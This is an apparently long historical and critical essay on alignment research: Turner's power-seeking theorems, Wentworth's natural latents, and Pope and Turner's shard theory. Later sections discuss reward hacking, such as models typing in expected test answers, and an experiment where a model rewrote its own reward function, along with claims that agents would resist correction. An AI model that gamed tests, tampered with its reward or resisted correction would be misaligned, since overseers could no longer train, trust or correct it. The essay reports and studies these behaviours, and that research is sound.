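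The larger error was in how people, including Turner, used the theorems. The abstract of his dissertation says that since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems support a claim about "most reward functions", counting rearrangements equally. The claim about probability also requires assuming that training picks goals roughly as a random shuffle would, and Turner had no argument for that. He and Thorstad both reached this objection, Thorstad through moral psychology and Turner by thinking about how training works.

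Turner's use of problem relaxation went wrong because he didn't notice one of his simplifications. He knew he had assumed perfect choices and went back to remove that assumption, but he had also set aside the question of where an agent's goals come from, and he never tried to restore it. Filan's end-to-end picture would have needed a box for the origin of goals, and drawing it in 2019 might have shown Turner that he had nothing to put there.

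## Natural abstractions, 2020 to 2026

Turner's theorems don't explain where an agent's goals come from. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has worked since about 2020 on the related question of what a goal can be about. People care about trees, cars and each other, but a complete description of the world as quantum fields wouldn't mention any of these. Before engineers can make an AI care whether a tree is healthy, they need to know whether anything inside the AI corresponds to what people mean by a tree.

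In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of mind that learn in our world will settle on roughly the same summaries of it. The second is that these are mostly the summaries people already use. The third is that they mostly consist of information that is still relevant far from its source.

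Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Every collision between two molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the forecast after twenty collisions, which takes air molecules a few billionths of a second. The collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so soon only these three numbers help predict the gas. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), this holds whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. Soares, whom Wentworth quotes, adds that only something close to omniscient could do better, since it would have to know the starting positions almost perfectly and simulate every collision.

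The hypothesis matters for alignment because, if it is true, people and AI systems would share a vocabulary. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes one way to use this. Researchers would look through an AI's internal concepts for one that makes a good goal, then alter the AI so that its planning aims at that concept. This can work only if the AI has such a concept and researchers can recognize it.

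### Learning from bacteria and markets

Wentworth came to abstraction through two systems unrelated to AI. One was the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by swimming onward while the concentration around it rises, and stopping, tumbling and setting off in a random direction when it falls. Biologists describe the cell as modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations contain only changing chemical quantities. Wentworth wanted a method for deriving the cell's goals and its model of the world from such equations.

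He tried a simple version, searching a published set of equations that describe this behavior for a basic type of probabilistic model. The search was hopelessly unstable because far too many answers fitted. He concluded that people must rely on extra constraints when they see the cell as an agent. One likely constraint is that the parts of a world model should correspond to real things outside the cell, which raises the question of what counts as a thing.

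His other system was the stock market. Economists say that nobody can reliably make money from an efficient market without taking risks. Well-known theorems imply that a trader who can't be exploited must behave as if maximizing some fixed measure of value. So Wentworth tried to work out what a market maximizes, and then came across a result in economics showing that it needn't maximize anything. Suppose that the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might now swap the two stocks one for one, or two for one, depending on whether the traders who prefer Apple or those who prefer Google got richer along the way. The theorems had assumed that preferences don't depend on history.

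He hopes ordinary systems will give researchers ideas for defining an ideal agent. If a real system doesn't fit the definition, something in the mathematics is wrong. The market exposed a hidden assumption, but the bacterium showed only that something was missing.

### The Telephone Theorem

Information passed down a long enough line either gets through almost perfectly or disappears. In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player passes on the wrong word one time in ten. The message is right 90% of the time after one whisper, 66% after five, and 51% after twenty, which is hardly better than guessing. But if the players always preserve some feature of a longer message, such as its length, the last player can still tell what it was.

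Wentworth made this precise in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the nth. The amount of information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can fall from one step to the next but never rise, and it can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit hardly anything more is lost, which means that the later players are passing on whatever remains almost perfectly. Wentworth showed that information can survive a step perfectly only if there are functions for which

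fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and fₙ(Mₙ) carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. He calls this a deterministic constraint.

To prove it, let fₙ(Mₙ) be the odds that a listener should give to each possible original message after hearing Mₙ. If the next message contains exactly the same information, the next listener must arrive at the same odds, so fₙ(Mₙ) passes down the line unchanged.

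The theorem applies to physics because objects directly affect only their immediate surroundings. Heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through successive layers of air, and each layer acts as a player in the game. For the gas in a box, the layers are moments in time, and energy is one of the quantities that are passed along.

The constraints need to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with a random error of about 1 millimetre, then cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Individual strings drift further from the original length, but the average length changes less with each generation because more errors cancel out. The variances of these changes add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 square millimetre, so after a thousand rounds the average is still about as accurate as one direct copy of the original. A single chain of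 a thousand copies would be off by about 32 millimetres.

One reader thought the mathematics "pretty tautological". In this reader's view, the theorem shows only that a listener can keep the odds and forget the message, and that the odds eventually settle down. It gives no way to get from a huge table of odds to something as useful as temperature. The reader also noticed that the theorem holds fixed what one wants to know about and moves the observer further away. We mostly use concepts the other way round, summarizing what is nearby to predict many distant things.

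These criticisms seem right about what Wentworth had proved, but he valued the theorem largely as a guide to where to look. Checking neighbouring layers for matching quantities is much easier than calculating odds across a whole system, and the theorem greatly narrowed his idea of what kind of mathematical object a concept might be. The theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, he writes in *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023).

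### From distance to redundancy

Filan raised a further difficulty when he interviewed Wentworth. He described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other broadcasting the heart rates of everyone inside. The information that survives at a distance depends on which way the observer walks. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions can give different summaries. He said that other versions of the theory don't need layers and are instead based on which patches of the world share information. The broadcast would then be a summary belonging to one cone of air, much as a gear's speed belongs to the gear.

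By February 2022 he was describing abstractions as redundant information, meaning information that could be recovered from many separate places. One can find it by erasing one small part of a system, refilling that part at random using the probabilities implied by the rest of the system, and repeating this for other parts. Information recorded in only one place soon disappears, while redundant information keeps being restored from the other copies.

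This procedure has trouble with finite systems. If you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then repeatedly redraw one flip using the other 999 as a guide, the number of heads drifts slightly, and eventually no trace of the original number is left. That information lasts permanently only if there are infinitely many flips. Real systems are finite and their parts never match exactly, so a theory that required infinitely many parts in perfect agreement couldn't be applied to them.

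### Natural latents

By the end of 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a version that avoided both requirements. A latent variable is something that an agent infers instead of observing, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They call a latent Λ natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

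- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For every value λ, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ = λ) = P(X₁ | Λ = λ) × P(X₂ | Λ = λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part determines Λ by itself. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose a factory fills two boxes a day, paints both in that day's color and puts a random number of screws in each, chosen separately. The color is a natural latent because either box reveals it and, once the color is known, examining one box doesn't help predict the other. The color together with the number of screws in the first box also makes the boxes independent, but it isn't a natural latent because the second box doesn't reveal that number. Whether the color is warm can be learned from either box, but knowing only that doesn't make the boxes independent, because the exact shade of one still predicts the shade of the other.

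The main theorem is that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. The proof is short when there are only two parts, X₁ and X₂, and both conditions hold exactly. Once the mediator's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Suppose the redundant variable could still be red or blue with equal probability. X₁ and X₂ would each indicate a color independently, so a quarter of the time X₁ would indicate red and X₂ blue. But the redundancy condition requires them to always agree, so the redundant variable can have only one value once the mediator is fixed.

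Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is. The theorem provides this guarantee if her latent is natural. Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

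Both conditions can hold approximately, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Mediation holds to within ε if X₁ and X₂ share at most ε bits of information once Λ is fixed. Redundancy holds to within ε if at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing either part alone. The mediator then determines the redundant variable to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

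Suppose Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. If the first run has 900 heads, she should expect about 900 in the second, so for her the runs are not independent. But if she already knew that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, she would learn nothing about the second run from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only roughly, because she can estimate the bias from either run alone to within about three percentage points.

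Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder summary, whether most of the flips in the first run were heads. The second run nearly always gives the same answer, except when the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half and the majority could go either way. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The majority isn't a natural latent, since it leaves out most of what the two runs have in common.

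The result depends on how one divides the flips. The coin's bias is redundant across two long runs, but far from redundant across 2,000 separate flips, because one flip gives very little information about the coin. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division. Turner's theorems similarly depended on how one divides the world into states.

The theorem also assumes that both agents' latents explain the dependence between the parts. So it shows that Alice can safely use natural latents if she wants to be understood, but it doesn't show that minds will use them, which is the hypothesis. Wentworth had told Filan in 2022 that the mathematics didn't yet address that question. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons for optimism. A natural latent is both the smallest variable that mediates and the largest variable that is redundant. A system with limited capacity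 to pass information along should favor the first property, and one that needs to cope with faulty inputs should favor the second.

### A proof that failed

Researchers who test for natural latents in data often prefer a looser redundancy condition. According to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, this condition requires only that any one part give about the same information about Λ as all the parts together, so Λ can stay somewhat uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a latent satisfies the looser condition, there is also a latent that satisfies the strict one.

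In August 2025 they published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they thought was an important step. They considered two variables, X₁ and X₂, that contain nearly the same information about a latent Λ. If a new latent is sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₁ alone, it should be nearly as redundant as Λ, and they claimed to have proved that the error grows at most ninefold.

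Their proof scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then used an approximation for tiny errors. That approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities it compares to be close to 1. Scaling 0.2 and 0.1 down to 0.002 and 0.001 makes the gap between them a hundred times smaller, but one is still double the other, so the approximation is no better than before.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood discovered this in October, after finding a counterexample that put almost all the probability on a single outcome and in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding errors. Their critics did the same at first, and one spent a full day looking for the bug before they redid the calculation with software that handles very small numbers more precisely. An example in which the error could grow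 without limit soon followed.

Wentworth and Lorell posted their reactions underneath as they checked, and quickly became more than 80% confident that this was a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory". On 31 October Lorell published a replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, and began it by saying that he and Wentworth had been wrong. The replacement proves a similar result using a different measure of error. The old measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q by averaging log(P/Q) over the outcomes, weighted by P. It therefore gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under P but common under Q, and a commenter suggested that this was why the first result failed. The new measure compares both distributions with their midpoint and treats them alike. Under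 this measure, no error in the new latent exceeds five times the sum of the original errors.

Lorell wasn't sure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure, and wanted a better reason to switch than that it made a proof work. The two theorems about Alice and Bob don't rely on the failed result. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post by another writer, gives an alternative proof of the main theorem.

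Wentworth and Lorell had run the right test on a toy case and got the right answer, but they trusted the proof more than the test. Publishing the full argument brought in two people with a reason to work through the strange cases.

### The plans, year by year

At the end of each year since 2021, Wentworth has published a post on his alignment plan and how it is going. He wrote these posts before he knew how things would turn out, so they are better evidence than most accounts in this field.

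In *The Plan* (December 2021), John Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. He expected to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He hoped they would make concepts measurable, as the thermometer had done for heat, so that a researcher could test whether a trained network had learned the concept of a tree.

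*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried and failed to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An attempt on a network that generates images had gone "quite well". Overall, theory had moved faster than he expected and practice slower. He said this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. He also regretted accepting nearly every conference and workshop invitation in the first half of the year.

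Wentworth's 2023 post described natural latents as the year's clearest progress. They worked for finite systems and for any probabilistic model. They also worked under approximation, and the earlier mathematics' failure to do so had been its biggest problem. With that problem solved, he and Lorell turned to making the theory work in practice.

They chose to build an image editor. An image-generating network would produce the pictures, and users would edit them by adjusting natural latents inside it. If the theory was right, these latents should match human concepts, so a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing anything else. To build it quickly, they took the easiest and crudest option at each step. They thought it would probably fail, but expected to learn something useful if it did.

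Wentworth (2024), in *The Plan − 2024 Update*, calls the project "a pretty major mistake" that took three to four months, didn't work very well and taught them very little. He doesn't explain why there was so little feedback, but it may be because every component of the method was a shortcut. A bad picture could have come from the theory, the crude way of calculating the latents, or the network, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the picture. Garrabrant's Benford test had also produced months of failure, but each failure showed that a particular algorithm gave the wrong odds on a particular kind of sentence.

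A reader asked how this fitted with the 2022 image experiment, which had gone well. Wentworth replied that the earlier experiment used a small network trained on handwritten digits, and that the two efforts had worked about equally well. In 2022 he had been satisfied if anything in the picture moved naturally. So the standard behind a phrase like "quite well" can change from one yearly post to the next.

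He and Lorell also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Simulating a fluid molecule by molecule takes far too long, so engineers decide which averages to track at each scale and program them by hand. A simulator based on a theory of natural summaries should be able to find those averages automatically, and Wentworth thought it could make existing simulators obsolete. By the end of 2024 the attempt had produced nothing notable. Fluid simulation did have an advantage over the image editor as a test of the theory, because there are good independent ways to check whether a simulated fluid behaves correctly.

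By then he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he no longer expected the rest of the field to unite around a shared set of questions. In 2022 he had given a 40% chance that most researchers would turn to decoding the internal language of networks within a year or two. He now planned to do more of the work with a small group. He estimated that having Lorell as a collaborator had roughly tripled his own output, and that they needed another three- or fourfold increase to be on track. This estimate is his impression, not a measurement, but it fits the record. Natural latents date from their time together, and he says they had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020.

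### Physical systems or trained networks

Wentworth has mainly studied what concepts an AI has by starting from mathematics and familiar examples, whereas most researchers with that question look inside AI systems. On a typical day he and Lorell talk through how the mathematics would apply to something familiar, such as a rigid object moving through space. They describe the object as a set of connected particles, then a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is, then a mesh that keeps being redrawn. Under a good theory, all three descriptions should yield the same object. If an idea passes this check, they program a small test, which takes days. Finding the next idea worth testing takes much longer.

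Wentworth argues that nobody can say much about how a network represents patterns in the world without a good account of the patterns. Researchers who begin with the network tend to decide in advance that single neurons, or directions in its internal space, are the units that carry concepts. When a unit turns out to represent several things at once, these researchers conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated. Wentworth thinks they chose the wrong units. As a student he believed, for similar reasons, that humans could not understand evolved organisms, until a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon persuaded him that cells are full of simple, recurring circuits.

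One commenter on the 2024 post worried that results from other settings would never carry over to deep learning. Wentworth was more worried that findings about today's networks wouldn't matter for future ones. For instance, if a future system works like a society of models exchanging messages, the relation between its words and its effects on the world will be quite different from that in today's networks.

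Wentworth prefers studying networks that generate images to studying language models, and this drew more disagreement. He argued that a pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" is a fact about text, and that getting from there to actual humans and dogs is a hard problem. An image network has to build a dog out of simpler visual patterns, so a researcher can follow how it does so. His main critic replied that the present questions about networks, such as why they become modular, probably have the same answers whatever data the network was trained on. Another reader said that images are a mess of pixels, while text comes already sorted into concepts. Wentworth answered that he wants to understand that sorting. The critic, who wanted to know different things, accepted that image networks suit that purpose but still thought there were good ways to make progress without starting there.

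Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most thorough critique of the research program in March 2023. They rigorously stated and proved some of its key results, then argued that the theory had serious gaps, that its relevance to alignment was doubtful and that Wentworth's way of working was part of the problem. Natural latents appeared later that year and dealt with at least one gap, the theory's reliance on infinite systems.

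A commenter on the 2025 post objected that Wentworth jumps from a few examples to a general theory, a fault Francis Bacon found in the followers of Aristotle. The commenter thought that natural latents lump together a particular rigid object and a category such as "tree", although linguists treat the difference as elementary. They recommended studying many individual words in detail first. Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, and guessed that some 10,000 people had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought that number was far too high and ranked Wentworth above most academic philosophers.

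There are few worked examples. Gases, coins, dice and rigid objects recur, and in each case the right summary is obvious beforehand. A theory that recovers temperature from a gas has therefore passed only an easy test. Finding a useful summary that nobody had thought of, as the fluid simulator would have needed to do, would be more convincing.

The same commenter also doubted that the concepts most relevant to alignment are natural in this sense. "Love" and "humor" may come easily to people because of how human minds work, and an AI built differently might have no use for them. The gas example doesn't address this doubt, since it concerns a summary that any observer would need. Wentworth hypothesizes only that human concepts are mostly natural, so he could accept some exceptions, but it would matter a great deal if human values were among them.

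Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from actual minds. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort pictures into "apple" and "not apple", so they must have a good idea of what might deserve a name before they hear the name. Researchers have found recognizable human concepts inside neural networks, merged separate networks into one, and reported that different networks increasingly represent the same data in similar ways. These findings support convergence, but babies have human brains, and most of the networks learned from pictures and text that humans chose to make. The findings are weaker evidence about a mind that has neither a human brain nor human-made training data.

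### Looking for the next foothold

In the 2025 update, Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold that he and Lorell have nearly finished using, and says they don't yet know what the next one will look like. The theory identifies which information matters at a distance but explains little about how the pieces fit together. For a gas, it might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables to track, but it gives no way to derive the law that connects them. It also doesn't explain how best to write the information down, or how to fill in realistic small-scale detail from the summary alone.

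He also wants to know why so many technical drawings, from circuit diagrams to flow charts, consist of boxes joined by lines. If every high-level description of the world takes this form, it should be possible to prove that it does. One reader suggested that we draw boxes and lines because people can't keep track of many interactions at once. Countless small effects make methanol freeze at −98°C rather than −96°C, and no textbook has a diagram of them because nobody could follow it. We draw diagrams of the things that diagrams suit, which is a problem for any attempt to learn what is natural from the descriptions people already use.

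Wentworth now divides the work into two approaches. The "territory-first" approach, which has taken up most of his time so far, is to look for features of physical systems that make some summaries better than others, as chaos does in a gas. The "mind-first" approach is to train several kinds of network on data from the physical world and look for regularities in what they all learn to represent. He says the second approach is much less developed, and that he and Lorell are working on it.

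He expects the mind-first approach to need something like singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. One commenter thought this would miss something important. The basic version of the theory describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting at once, whereas real training changes a network in small steps and keeps what helps. Training will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, but it might if the parts come in groups of 50 or fewer and each group helps a little. What a network learns then depends partly on the order in which it learns things, so two minds in the same world could end up with different concepts.

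## Shard theory and the move to experiments, 2022 to 2024

In early 2022 Quintin Pope asked Turner, a fellow doctoral student at Oregon State University, why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward centers directly instead of doing something rewarding. Neuroscientists know better than anyone how this might work, but hardly any of them want to try it.

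It is hard to see how evolution could have taught people to refuse an electrode in the brain's reward system. Our ancestors had only rough equivalents, such as psychoactive plants. If evolution gave people a dislike of tampering with their own reward, that dislike would have had to carry over to a situation quite unlike any that produced it. Alignment researchers would like AI systems to generalize that well, so Pope thought researchers should find out how humans do it.

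Turner's theorems on power-seeking had taken an agent's goals as given, and Pope was asking where goals come from. Turner also came to value questions like this because they must have an answer. Some people plainly care more about their friends than about their own reward circuits, so some process produces that care.

A commenter on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* suggested a more mundane explanation, that people are cautious about wireheading because they have only one brain and can't tell what they would become. A digital agent that could copy itself might try wireheading on a copy. If such caution is the whole explanation, humans are poor evidence about what an AI would do.

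### Publishing at 5%

After a few days, Turner noticed that he intuitively expected Pope to be broadly right but wasn't letting himself think so, because believing that anyone could solve the alignment problem seemed insufficiently skeptical. He decided this was silly, because if he could already predict that he would be more optimistic about the idea next week, he should be more optimistic now.

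He gave the idea about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. That left a 95% chance of looking a little foolish, but he thought the 5% was easily worth risking some of his reputation, so he tried to get more people to look at the idea quickly. A few years earlier, he would have held it back until he understood every part and called this prudence, but he now thought that would have been cowardice.

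One reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself, because a researcher has to build credibility through careful work before risking it on a long shot, and a few days was very little time to come round to a new idea. The 5% estimate is hard to fault in hindsight, since an idea with those odds usually fails. But Turner was considering the harm to his reputation, and the problem that later mattered most to him was the effort of explaining the idea to people who didn't accept it.

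### How a baby comes to value juice

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarizes the theory that Pope and Turner developed. Turner was by then a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. In the paper's example, someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward in the first person's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek the friend's company in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard.

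Shard theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex is mostly random at birth, that the brain learns by constantly predicting what will happen next, and that it strengthens whatever thoughts preceded a reward. Fairly simple inborn circuits deliver the reward. The genome can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but not one that responds to the idea of death, because that idea's location in the brain isn't set in advance. Turner doubted the textbook's claim about Pavlov's dogs for the same reason. He thought a genome could perhaps wire up a predictor of salivation, but not a detector for everything a dog might come to see as food.

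Shard theory's main example is a baby who happens to sip some apple juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the habit of grabbing a juice pouch that is in view. Later, the baby learns that objects still exist when she can't see them. She turns round, finds a pouch and drinks, and the reward now strengthens the habit of turning round when there is juice behind her. Gradually, she gains a set of habits that draw on her picture of the world and lead her to juice.

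She never acted because she expected her reward circuit to fire, so no habit of seeking that outcome grew stronger. When she is old enough to understand electrodes, she can predict that with a wire in her brain she would stop drinking juice, seeing friends and doing everything else she has come to care about. Pope and Turner's answer to the question about neuroscientists was therefore that her existing values count against the wire.

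The account also explains why most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but won't send money to save a distant one. They learned to care about children mostly by being with them, so they care most when a child is in front of them. The explanation is plausible, but the theory came after the observation, and other theories also predict that people care more about what they can see.

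### Nine claims

Shard theory became a collection of claims that people could accept or reject separately. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* repeats a list that Lawrence Chan, one of the critics of Wentworth's program, drew up in December 2022:

1. An agent is best understood as a collection of shards, each a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.
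2. Most shards are about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not about sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans, and past rewards have shaped how they bid.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what a trained agent is trying to achieve.
5. Shards that plan ahead will take control from those that only react. Someone who wants to stay healthy may avoid walking past the candy store, so the craving for candy gets fewer chances to act and grow stronger.
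6. An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and not much on the design of its network.
7. Developers can reliably shape those values by choosing what to reward and when.
8. It needn't be a problem if an agent's goals differ from its reward function, because developers can aim for good goals without first writing a perfect reward function.
9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

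Chan, who wasn't part of the group, warned that he might be misrepresenting it in places. He sympathized with the general picture but had reservations about every claim, and he thought the seventh in particular would be hard to achieve in practice. He pointed to small networks trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. These networks add by combining waves of a few frequencies. The original network used five frequencies, but when he trained four more on the same data from different random starting points, three used four and one used three. If chance affects how a network adds, it may also affect what an agent comes to value. However, networks can reach the same sums by different methods, so this evidence doesn't show that behavior would be equally hard to predict.

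### Reward without a goal

The fourth claim had the most influence on how people discuss training. Turner set it out in a 2022 essay arguing that reward is not what a trained system optimizes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Textbooks often describe such a system as trying to maximize its reward, and Turner had believed this throughout his doctorate.

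Consider a robot that can either pick up a piece of trash or ignore it. Its network produces a score z, and it picks up the trash with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose z starts at 0, so p is 1/2. If the robot picks up the trash and earns a reward R, one of the simplest training methods changes the score to

new z = z + α × R × (1 − p)

where α sets the size of the steps. With α = 1 and R = 2, z rises to 1 and p rises to about 0.73. The reward told the training program how far to move z. The robot never received it as an input, and the formula contains nothing that would make the robot want larger numbers. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue but isn't what the statue depicts.

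The argument about juice and electrodes also applies to the robot. Suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot becomes clever enough to understand this. It can predict that if it pressed the button itself, training would make it press the button more often in future. But its training has strengthened habits of dealing with trash, and becoming a button-presser would mean putting away less trash, so by its own standards it has a reason to leave the button alone.

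The argument doesn't rule out a reward-seeking robot. If the robot presses the button by accident early on, training will strengthen that behavior too. Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

Chan's objection was that training favors whichever system earns the most reward. If the goal in every training task is a red object, a system that seeks red things, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks reward will all score equally well, so training won't favor any of them. If developers then add tasks with blue goals, the red-seeker will score worse. Chan expects that as the range of tasks grows, fewer substitutes will match the reward everywhere, which leaves systems that pursue the reward itself. Turner had replied to the general form of this argument by pointing to evolution, which favored people who left many descendants but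 didn't produce people who care above all about having as many as possible. That shows that strong selection for a result needn't produce a desire for it, but it leaves open what very broad training will produce, so researchers can only settle this part of the dispute by looking at trained systems.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses another objection, from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. For instance, the Go and chess program AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its designers reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note to his essay limiting it to methods that adjust a system's habits directly, without planning through a model of the world.

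By 2025 people were asking Turner whether language models had proved him wrong, since they often engage in "reward hacking". For example, a model asked to write a program may type in the answers that the tests expect. Turner replied that the phrase covers two different things. A model that does this has found an unintended way to pass, whereas his essay was about systems that want the reward signal for its own sake and would tamper with it. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat, the last of which was rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model rewrote the function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. That experiment dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger systems that have followed. Turner also pointed out that nobody can reliably tell why a model took an action when different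 motives would have led to the same one.

He withdrew one argument, which assumed that a system would develop other goals before it knew what reward was, as children do. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that, in varied situations, chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time and interferes with the reward signal to get that reward.

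### Was it new, and was it a theory?

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, objected that many human values are highly heritable, which seems to conflict with a cortex that starts out mostly random. In reply to a similar point about political attitudes, Turner compared them to mathematical ability, which also runs in families although evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain parts of the brain learn, or how neurons tend to connect. This explanation makes heritability compatible with the theory but makes the theory harder to test, since almost any inherited difference could have such a cause.

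Another reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy. Turner said he didn't know, but speculated about culture and past disappointments. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* thought the theory was correct for very basic reinforcement learning systems, but wondered whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. Others complained that shard theory's supporters were so keen to reject the idea of a single rational agent that they never explained how a collection of shards could turn into one. The fifth claim partly answers this. Turner replied that he wasn't ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail.

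Several critics said there was little new in shard theory. One reader noticed that it closely resembled an existing account of how the lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. In that account, separate regions of the brain each bid for one action, such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. The reader took the resemblance as evidence that Pope and Turner were right. A later reviewer thought that most of the true claims had already appeared in the scientific literature, that the new claims were confused, and that the new vocabulary made the older work harder to find. Both reactions are reasonable, because an idea that people reach separately is more likely to be correct, but the later group deserves less credit for it.

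In October 2024, Turner said that he considered shard theory broadly correct, but that he and Pope never got far into its most interesting parts because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. He wasn't sure what he should have done differently, but he wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, which would have been easier for others to criticize and would have helped him notice sooner when he was going wrong. Chan had published such a list two years earlier. Turner also wished he had called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had led readers to expect precise predictions. He still hoped to supervise work on a formal version.

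Pope discussed the theory at length with Filan in AXRP (2023), and was more cautious about the evidence than about the approach. He compared an AI's values to a copy of a painting. A photograph reproduces the colors better than a human copyist can, but the copyist also reproduces some of the texture and smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. He argued that if we don't fully understand human values, we should try to recreate the process that forms them, because that may also capture parts we don't know about. This requires the machine's process to resemble the human one in the ways that matter. Pope thinks it does, since both people and language models learn mostly by prediction, with some reward on top.

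He admitted that most of the theory's successes explained things people already knew. In its favor, he cited the similarity between human learning and the best machine learning methods, and the way language models' apparent values change with the situation. He also predicted that a system pursuing the same goal in every context would be useless. One language model had learned to turn every conversation towards a wedding party. When it couldn't do this smoothly, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding.

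Pope and Turner drew nearly opposite lessons about how to think. In a comment on Turner's 2022 retrospective, Pope said his reasoning had improved when he stopped assigning probabilities to yes-or-no statements, such as whether human-level alignment would carry over to superintelligence, and instead tried to picture the whole range of learning processes that might have produced what he observed. Turner later regretted that they hadn't written down more such yes-or-no statements. The two habits may suit different stages of research, because a loose picture can help someone find an idea, but other people need definite claims to check it.

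### Leaving the argument

At the end of 2022 Turner switched to experiments. He said that AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference, that he was emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong, and that the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him that if he wanted people to adopt his view of the world, he should use it to do something they didn't know how to do. Somebody would then ask how he had done it, and he could tell them about shard theory.

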